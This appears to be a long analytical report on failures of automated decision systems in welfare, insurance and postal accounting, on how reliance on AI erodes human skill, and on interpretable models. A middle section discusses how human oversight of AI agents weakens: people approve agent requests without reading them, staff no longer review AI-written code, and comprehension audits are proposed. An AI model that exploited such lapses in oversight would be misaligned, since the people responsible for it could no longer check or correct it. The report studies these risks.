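Childcare providers exposed the problem, not caseworkers' checks. In 2014 officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped payments to about 300 of its families at once. The agency fought back and noticed that a tax official was recording which parents had two nationalities. A daycare centre in Almere found that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. DutchNews.nl (2019) reports that both took their concerns to the regulator, while the tax office denied using nationality in this way.

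The daycare centre could see the pattern because it knew many of the families. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later compared all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to face checks (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022).

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote a memo arguing that the office had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers set it aside. Two members of parliament and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept asking questions, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice". The cabinet resigned a month later.

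The regulator fined the finance ministry €2.75 million over the childcare benefit. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a second fine for the blacklist, which named 270,000 people. Both fines moved money within the state, so they can't have been much of a punishment.

### Compensation in 2026

By 2025 the government had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, and it pays each at least €30,000. The number of recognized victims is probably too high. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Officials had warned of this internally, but senior colleagues and politicians ignored them, which delayed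 help for people the state had actually wronged. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

The number of parents harmed may be nearer 20,000 than 40,000, if the sources who spoke to a newspaper are right. Their estimate is not an official recount, and neither figure includes partners or children.

Parents whose losses exceeded the first payment can claim more, and many are still waiting. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) explains that they can either tell their story to a foundation, which works out the damage, or list their losses themselves on a government website. Parents who use the website can get an offer in a month. The foundation takes three times as long, yet four in five parents choose it, perhaps because they don't want to deal with the ministry again.

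The foundation completes about 300 claims a month. Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, who wrote the 2017 memo, says it must complete at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. That target amounts to about 10,000 claims over fifteen months, which would take until the middle of 2029 at the present pace. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a member of parliament's questions to the government, cites a wait of 180 days before the foundation starts on a claim.

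The authorities had also taken about 2,000 children from these families into care. Statistics Netherlands found in 2022 that the families were more likely than others to face such measures, but it did not find that the scandal had increased the likelihood, since many already had other problems. The government promised to review all the files, but in September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the review would not go ahead for now. The children may get some redress through the courts instead. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a ruling published on November 25, 2026, in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children.

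### American insurers and nH Predict

Dutch officials have admitted what happened, but the American cases against health insurers are still in court, so much of what people say about them is allegation.

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for people covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. A patient on one of these plans may need weeks in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, makes a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long the stay will last by comparing the patient with earlier patients.

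Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), by a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry. Lokken's estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who deviated from it. Potter also cites reporting by the news site STAT on internal documents, which set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's estimate.

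UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool makes decisions. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a planning aid that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment in time for a patient's discharge. About 2,000 nurses, therapists and other coordinators may approve care, but only the roughly 122 physicians employed as medical directors may refuse it. The company says they do so without relying on nH Predict.

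Even if all of that is true, the tool could still affect who loses care. The company says coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. A physician can end a stay only if a coordinator refers it to her, so earlier reviews could lead to more refusals even though the tool did not decide any of them.

The lawsuit is best known for its 90% error rate, which comes from the patients' allegation that over 90% of the UnitedHealth refusals that were appealed were overturned. According to Potter, they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be about 20 appeals, of which about 18 succeeded. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably well below 90%, but it could still be high. Potter gives better-documented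 figures for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval, patients appealed about 12% of them, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. That makes roughly 300,000 reversals and leaves about 2.8 million refusals that nobody challenged.

Patients have four levels of appeal, and in the meantime they must pay for care themselves or go without it. The patients who sued also allege that UnitedHealth answered successful appeals with new refusals and paid any claim that got near the final level, so that no case reached a court. The US District Court, District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let them sue without finishing the appeals. The judge had to treat their allegations as true at that stage, so he did not decide whether UnitedHealth had done these things.

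The judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's contracts, in which the company told customers that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The court may therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without deciding whether nH Predict was accurate.

A magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about how the tool works, what it was meant to achieve and who oversaw it, but allowed it to withhold the data, rules and source code (US District Court, District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The patients' expert reports were due on October 14, 2026. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected customers, and set a trial-ready date of about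 December 6, 2027. In September, Elkins asked both sides to propose new dates, so these may have changed.

Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) explains that part of the suit survived because it concerns whether the contract allows AI in reviewing claims. Cigna is fighting a lawsuit over a different system, which the complaint alleges let its doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second.

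The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had more access than the patients did, and its majority staff used UnitedHealth's own data in an October 2024 report. The company's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The cause of the increase is less certain. NaviHealth brought new reviewers, training and targets along with its algorithm, and any of these could have raised the refusal rate.

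### Half a percent of scores in Poland

UnitedHealth's defence depends on the people between the tool and the patient using their own judgement. Figures from Poland show how often staff in a comparable position did so.

In 2014 the Polish labour ministry began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk entered answers to 24 questions on topics such as age, education and willingness to work, and a computer assigned the profile. People in the third profile, rated furthest from finding a job, were eligible for much less help than people in the other two. The clerk didn't know how the computer weighted the answers, and the unemployed person had no effective way to appeal.

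Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported in 2015 that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The profiles could have been nearly always right, but if even 5% were wrong, clerks corrected at most 12% of the errors. Clerks told researchers that they lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors or thought the computer was more objective than they were. Participants in experiments on automation bias disagreed with the computer much more often, so people may be more willing to overrule it in a laboratory than in a busy office.

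The formula used a fixed set of points and no machine learning. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had used a ministerial regulation to set rules that the law required to be in a statute. The government abolished the scheme the next year.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

To pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, Amsterdam tried a model that people could read. Its officials had just seen the childcare scandal bring down the Dutch government. If the main problem is that nobody can explain the scores, such a model should avoid it.

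Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* investigated the project, called Smart Check, in 2025. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, sex and age. Each score was the sum of separate contributions from these characteristics, so staff could see which ones had raised it. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, and tested it for bias before using it.

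The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants, although it had no direct information about migration status or sex. Developers reduced these gaps by giving some training cases more weight. In April 2023 the city began a three-month pilot on real applications, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding real problems. The city had hoped to save about €2.4 million a year and spare some 125 people from debts. After spending roughly €500,000, it dropped the project in November 2023.

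A three-month pilot wrongly flags few people in each group, so some of the reversal may have been chance. The weak performance is less likely to be. An explanation can show staff which characteristics raised a score, but it can't make those characteristics good predictors of who has filled in a form wrongly.

Smart Check was still handled much better than the other failures. The city decided beforehand what would count as success, measured it and stopped when the results were poor. The pilot didn't leave thousands of families in debt, though caseworkers, who can also be biased, went on choosing whom to investigate.

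### Robodebt and Horizon

Australia and Britain show that an institution can do comparable harm with ordinary software.

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income across fortnights, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. The calculation was simple, but the letters didn't explain it. Officials had previously asked employers what someone earned in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips up to seven years old to prove that they didn't owe the money.

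The welfare department's lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme would need a change in the law. The government had promised large savings in its budget and went ahead without changing the law. When people appealed to a tribunal, some members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department generally accepted each decision for that case only and kept the scheme running, so none of the decisions became a binding precedent. (The patients suing UnitedHealth allege a similar tactic.) In 2019, facing a case in the Federal Court, the government conceded that it could not base a debt on averaged income alone.

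Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government repaid or cancelled the debts. It agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "crude and cruel".

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office from 1999. Bugs made it show shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, had contracts that required them to make up any shortfall. They couldn't see enough of the system's records to find the cause, and helpline staff told some of them that nobody else had the same problem. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900, including in cases that other prosecutors brought.

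English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. Fujitsu's engineers could understand the faults and kept a log of known errors, but the faults were hidden from the subpostmasters. In 2019 a group of 555 subpostmasters won a High Court judgment that the Horizon system had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash subpostmasters' convictions. The public inquiry's first report, in 2025, said the false shortfalls may have led at least 13 people to kill themselves.

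### How much of the blame belongs to the model?

| Case | Machine learning? | Could staff see the reason for a result? | Could people get mistakes corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | Yes | No | Rarely before 2019 |
| nH Predict | Probably | Disputed | Often on appeal, but few appealed |
| Polish profiles | No | No | Hardly ever |
| Smart Check | Yes | Yes | The city stopped the pilot |
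| Robodebt | No | Yes | One at a time |
| Horizon | No | Usually not | Rarely before 2019 |

None of this required machine learning. Secrecy was much more common, and in Britain and Australia somebody could have explained the results all along. In Burrell's terms, these failures mostly came from deliberate concealment rather than complexity.

The Dutch case is the best one for separating the causes, because it involved a learned model, weak appeals and political pressure. If the tax office had used the same model but required parents to repay only what they couldn't justify, a bad score would have cost the mother in the example €500 instead of €10,000. If the office had kept its harsh rule but chosen claims at random, the burden would have fallen more evenly, but families would still have had to repay everything over small mistakes. The model helped determine which families were harmed, but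 the harm was so severe because of the rule and the courts that upheld it.

The model's opacity deserves part of the blame. It probably also made the discrimination last longer, because nobody who handled the files could see that nationality was a factor. But removing the model would not have saved the families whom officials singled out without it, as they did in Eindhoven in 2014.

The 2024 parliamentary inquiry spread responsibility more widely, finding that the government had broken the law and that politicians and the press had whipped up alarm about fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Amnesty International adds that the tax office was expected to recover enough money to justify the cost of its checks, so it had a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

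Other institutions had similar incentives, because they gained from errors that harmed other people. Robodebt was supposed to save the government money, the Post Office kept the money that subpostmasters paid in, and an insurer spends less when patients go home sooner. Amsterdam's officials had the opposite incentive, because another scandal would have hurt them more than a failed project. This incentive probably protected applicants more than the readable model did, but one city is thin evidence, and the readable model may have made the officials more willing to look for faults.

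These cases can't show how often such failures happen. Parliaments don't hold inquiries into software that makes correct payments, and nobody has counted those successes. Some failures are missing too, because people who never learn that a score affected them can't complain about it.

Choosing cases this way also exaggerates the importance of appeals. If a working appeal system had caught the Dutch errors in the first month, the tax office would have corrected a few hundred claims and no committee would have investigated it. Almost any fault that grows large enough for an inquiry must have got past the appeals, so it isn't surprising that inquiries keep finding weak appeal systems. A fair test would count the errors at institutions that used similar models with strong and weak appeal systems, including institutions where nothing went wrong.

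## Whether reliance on AI reduces human understanding

Many of the Polish clerks who almost never overruled the computer had presumably assessed unemployed people without it before 2014. A clerk who joined later would have had less practice, and so less reason to trust her own judgment over the computer's result. If relying on a system weakens the skills people need to check it, human oversight that works today could fail in ten years even if the system does not change.

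### Losing practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they keep an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Suppose an operator used to correct the pressure in a tank 20 times a shift, or about 4,000 times a year. If software now handles all but one in a thousand of these corrections, she makes four a year. The software couldn't manage those four, so they are probably harder than most of the corrections she used to make.

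Bainbridge added that people lose concentration within about half an hour when watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. She also thought the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and whose successors would never acquire the same skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

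Her argument applies even to software that isn't opaque, since an operator who understood every line of it would still be out of practice. But opacity takes away one way of staying competent, because operators can't learn from the software's decisions if they can't see the reasons for them.

### Programmers who let AI write the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn Trio, a code library that was new to them. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that could write correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

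Anthropic, which ran the experiment, sorted the people with the assistant by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
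| Had it write code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the average score was about 33% for the first twelve people and about 69% for the other twelve, slightly higher than for the engineers who had no AI. The higher score is encouraging, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

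Programmers also need to understand the particular program they are responsible for. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. Students with the agent built better programs in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

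The students then had to add three features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started from better programs. When the researchers compared students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. With the agent, beginners also wrote programs as accurate as those of more skilled students, so a teacher or manager who saw only the finished work couldn't have told who understood it.

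*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller gap between code that people had written themselves and code they had asked an AI to write. Thirty-five students, academics and developers looked for faults planted in both. On average, they found 11% more of the faults in their own code and took 20% less time. Each program was a single short function, which a person can easily reread. Nobody can reread all of a large system, so what people remember probably matters more there.

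### Doctors who get used to help

Most of the people in these experiments were still learning. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

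The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for other direct evidence that AI reduces clinicians' unaided skill and found none.

The Polish study was observational, however, and the software wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see other patients, and they performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although such software usually raises the rate in trials. That suggests that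 different patients or a heavier workload lowered detection rates both with and without the software, though a general decline in the doctors' attention could also have lowered them.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years in medicine to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when the software was off. If so, patients were still worse off, but the decline should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

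A later trial fits that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. The increase from 31.9% to 36.3% could be due to chance.

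The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out harm. The margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. And if the software fails at a hospital that has adopted AI permanently, its doctors won't have had months to recover.

### An essay experiment that proves little

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users' brain signals were the least coordinated. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them.

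In their critique, *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that the experiment needed about 159 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they allowed for chance results. Their paper also contradicts itself on which group quoted more accurately in the final session, which only 18 people attended.

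The finding about quotations is more solid but less interesting. People were bad at quoting sentences they hadn't written, which would also be true if a friend had written the essay for them. The search-engine users quoted their essays as well as people with no help, so outside help doesn't always have this effect. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the ChatGPT users understood their essays' arguments, because Kosmyna and colleagues asked about the arguments but didn't report the answers.

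### Code that AI companies no longer read

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote an Anthropic employee who on some days realizes that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and cite an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at code now. If staff don't read what the AI wrote, they could build a fault into the next model and find it only after training, when it is expensive to fix.

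*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026) reports a survey of developers. They said that when they worked with AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, but they found and fixed bugs about as often as they did without it.

Bodkin and colleagues also examined AI projects whose records are public. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%, to 2.83 times its earlier level. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for code with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for code with such signs. Multiplying these by the growth in output (2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3 and 2.83 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0) suggests that reviewers are writing as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spreading them over far more code. This estimate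 is rough because the figures don't cover exactly the same code.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of AI agents as well as the amount they produce. An agent sometimes stops to ask the user's permission. To answer sensibly, users need to know what it has already done, what it will do next and what might go wrong. But that information is lengthy, arrives quickly and is scattered across several places, so users take shortcuts, such as approving the plan and assuming the agent will follow it, or accepting code because it passed its tests. After enough harmless requests, they may stop reading them.

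Each time someone overseeing an agent carelessly approves its work, she also loses some practice at judging it, which is Bainbridge's point. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies train models on people's feedback, so poor oversight could make later agents worse. They want developers to build in pauses before risky steps and help users catch up on what the agent has done. They also want employers to rotate the people who oversee agents and make sure those people keep their skills.

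Their case is strongest on overload, which will be familiar to people who have supervised AI agents. Their evidence for a lasting loss of skill, which includes the essay experiment, is weaker.

### Testing the people instead of the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies use comprehension audits to check whether their staff understand what they are building. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the way a model learns, and questions the people who directed the work and accepted its results. These staff get little notice, and the meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer the questions.

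The team has to explain how the parts fit together, what the code does, how it can fail and why the team made its choices. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone can answer each important one. The team must also know its main results, but it can pass without explaining why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry could.

If the team fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the auditors confirm that someone understands it. After repeated failures, that part of the company would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, and the company may not punish team members for failing.

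Auditors can't question everyone about everything, so they would take a sample. If a share p of all contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail, nine audits give 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%.

| Share that would fail | Chance that nine audits find a failure | Audits needed for a 90% chance |
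|---|---|---|
| 25% | 92% | 9 |
| 10% | 61% | 22 |
| 5% | 37% | 45 |

Nine audits would probably reveal a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss an occasional one. The formula also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognized only half, the 92% would drop to 70%.

No AI company has tried this. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the staff about 150, which a large company could easily manage. It would be harder to find auditors who know enough about the work and don't depend on the company for money or access. Nobody knows yet whether teams that pass would make fewer dangerous mistakes.

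### Proofs that are right before anyone understands them

Code that nobody has read may be wrong, but in mathematics, people can now know that an AI's answer is right before they understand why.

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A well-known shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a similar one for the permanent. The new proofs show that none exists, at least for methods that only add and multiply.

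The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians could therefore rely on the theorem as soon as they had confirmed that Lean had checked the statement they cared about. But mathematicians also read proofs for ideas they can use on other problems, and checking a proof in Lean doesn't give them those ideas.

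A proof is much less troubling than an unexplained result from a neural network, because people with enough skill and time can follow every step. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. When people do this work, they reduce what Zittrain calls intellectual debt.

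But they may not keep up. Aaronson mentioned another AI-assisted result that would have been among the best of 2025, yet he had almost forgotten it within days.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. Its organizers say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now require a video of an author explaining each paper and accept no more than five submissions per person. Even so, the public list had reached 1,665 papers in November, compared with about 800 for earlier conferences.

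A video is a much weaker test than a comprehension audit, because an author can read out an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. A separate group of faculty has urged hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their own papers, a test that would be harder to fake.

### Feeling that one understands

Having to explain something can also show people that they understand it less well than they thought. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips, lower after trying to explain how the devices worked.

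The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could spread illusions of this kind through science, leaving people with less understanding even as research output grows. Researchers with an accurate model may believe they understand whatever it predicts. They may also think they are exploring every possibility when they are only asking questions that AI can answer. For example, a psychologist who replaces volunteers with chatbots can run a hundred surveys in an afternoon but may stop studying anything a chatbot can't do, such as panic in a crowd. Researchers may also treat the AI as neutral when it reflects the views of the people who built it and wrote its training data.

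They reason from what psychologists know about how people judge their own knowledge, and didn't measure any of this among scientists who use AI. Balepur's students provide some evidence against them, because those who used the agent weren't under an illusion and reported understanding their code less well. These students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, so recognizing the problem may not be enough to make people change how they work.

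### When AI teaches

AI can also give people explanations they would otherwise never get. Engineers quoted in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said that it helped them understand unfamiliar code and new ideas faster. People sometimes misjudge how much they have learned, but some experiments support the engineers' view. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites one with 69 learners aged 10 to 17, in which using AI to generate code did not harm learning. In a 2025 experiment at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class, and in less time.

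The effect of AI on students' understanding seems to depend a great deal on how the tool is designed. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics exercises to do with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot that offered hints instead of answers, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the exercises than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students who got hints did even better on the exercises, and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

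Many students probably take AI's answers when left to themselves. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Other things changed in those years too, but the result fits the Turkish experiment.

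### The studies nobody has done

Most of these studies measured the effects of relying on AI over minutes, weeks or a few months, and the longer ones are hard to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without the software did not fall, but point out that doctors may improve over that long anyway. Their own trial also ran for more than three years, but had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which maps this research, argues that researchers already have the instruments to fill the gaps.

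One useful study would follow new doctors or programmers for several years, randomly assign some of them to do part of their work without AI, and test everyone's unaided skill each year. It would also need to test whether participants notice the AI's mistakes. Losing the ability to do a job by hand may not matter if software does it reliably, just as few people now need long division. But someone still has to recognize a wrong answer, and that may or may not require the old skill.

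Such a study could also test Bainbridge's prediction about later generations of operators. The Polish doctors had all learned to find adenomas before they had software to help them, so even if their skills declined, they had skills to recover. Doctors who have never worked without the software, many of whom are still in training, may not have those skills.

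## Whether models can be made understandable

As people lose practice at checking a system's work, it matters more that the system is easy to check. A developer can build a simple model, use a separate method to explain a complicated one, or study its internal workings.

### Rudin's rule list

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should use simple models for high-stakes decisions. She calls it a myth that a readable model has to be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, or tables in which each column is meaningful by itself, such as a borrower's income.

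Her best-known example is COMPAS, the tool the judge consulted in Loomis's case, which uses more than 130 facts about a defendant. A program called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, learned these rules from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
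3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.005, a rule earns its place only by removing at least half a percentage point of error. The program can prove that whole families of lists are worse without trying each one, so it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

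*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that CORELS lists predicted about 66.5% of new cases correctly and COMPAS about 66.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be correct a little over half the time. The comparison also reduced COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no, which discards some of the information in the score.

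COMPAS also isn't a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. So the result shows that the courts gained no accuracy from using a secret model with 130 questions, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network. Rudin relies on other studies for that claim, in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as models people could understand.

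The short rule list is easier to use correctly because it needs only age, sex and earlier offences. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 3% with those three entries and about 73% with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The rule list's omissions are also easier to see. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. The rule list leaves it out too, but a judge can see that in a few seconds.

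Anyone can also see that the first rule treats young men worse than young women, and object to it. But the list, like COMPAS, still wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin suggests that there is rarely a single best model for a limited set of records, and that many different models may fit it almost equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large enough, some of the models in it are probably simple.

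The two breast-biopsy scorecards, for example, were equally accurate but gave the same woman a 23% and a 35% risk of cancer. Rudin considers this variety an advantage, because a doctor can choose the model that makes the most medical sense. However, the patient's estimated risk then depends on which model the doctor chooses.

She also argues that people who can understand a model can improve its data. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Her team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the records and refitting the models.

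In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain how it worked. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

Her team's entry was an additive model. Such a model has a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results:

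score = f₁(time in job) + f₂(down payment) + f₃(income) + …

The three-factor loan card is a crude version, with a single step in each curve. A fuller model could give the car buyer some credit for eight months in her job, more for a year, and almost nothing extra after five years. She could see from each curve how it affected her score. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds the sensible condition that the model has to be simple enough to follow. Nobody would follow two hundred curves.

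### What the comparisons found

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. They concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Readable models therefore do not always do worse, but a developer could still lose accuracy by using one on a particular dataset.

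In *XNNTab* (2025), which introduces another interpretable method, the performance lost by using a readable model varies across datasets. The paper scores models from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed cases and false alarms. On five of seven datasets, the better of two old readable methods, logistic regression and a decision tree, came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, it was 0.10 and 0.19 behind. Logistic regression alone sometimes did badly, scoring 0.36 on one dataset where the best black box scored 0.97.

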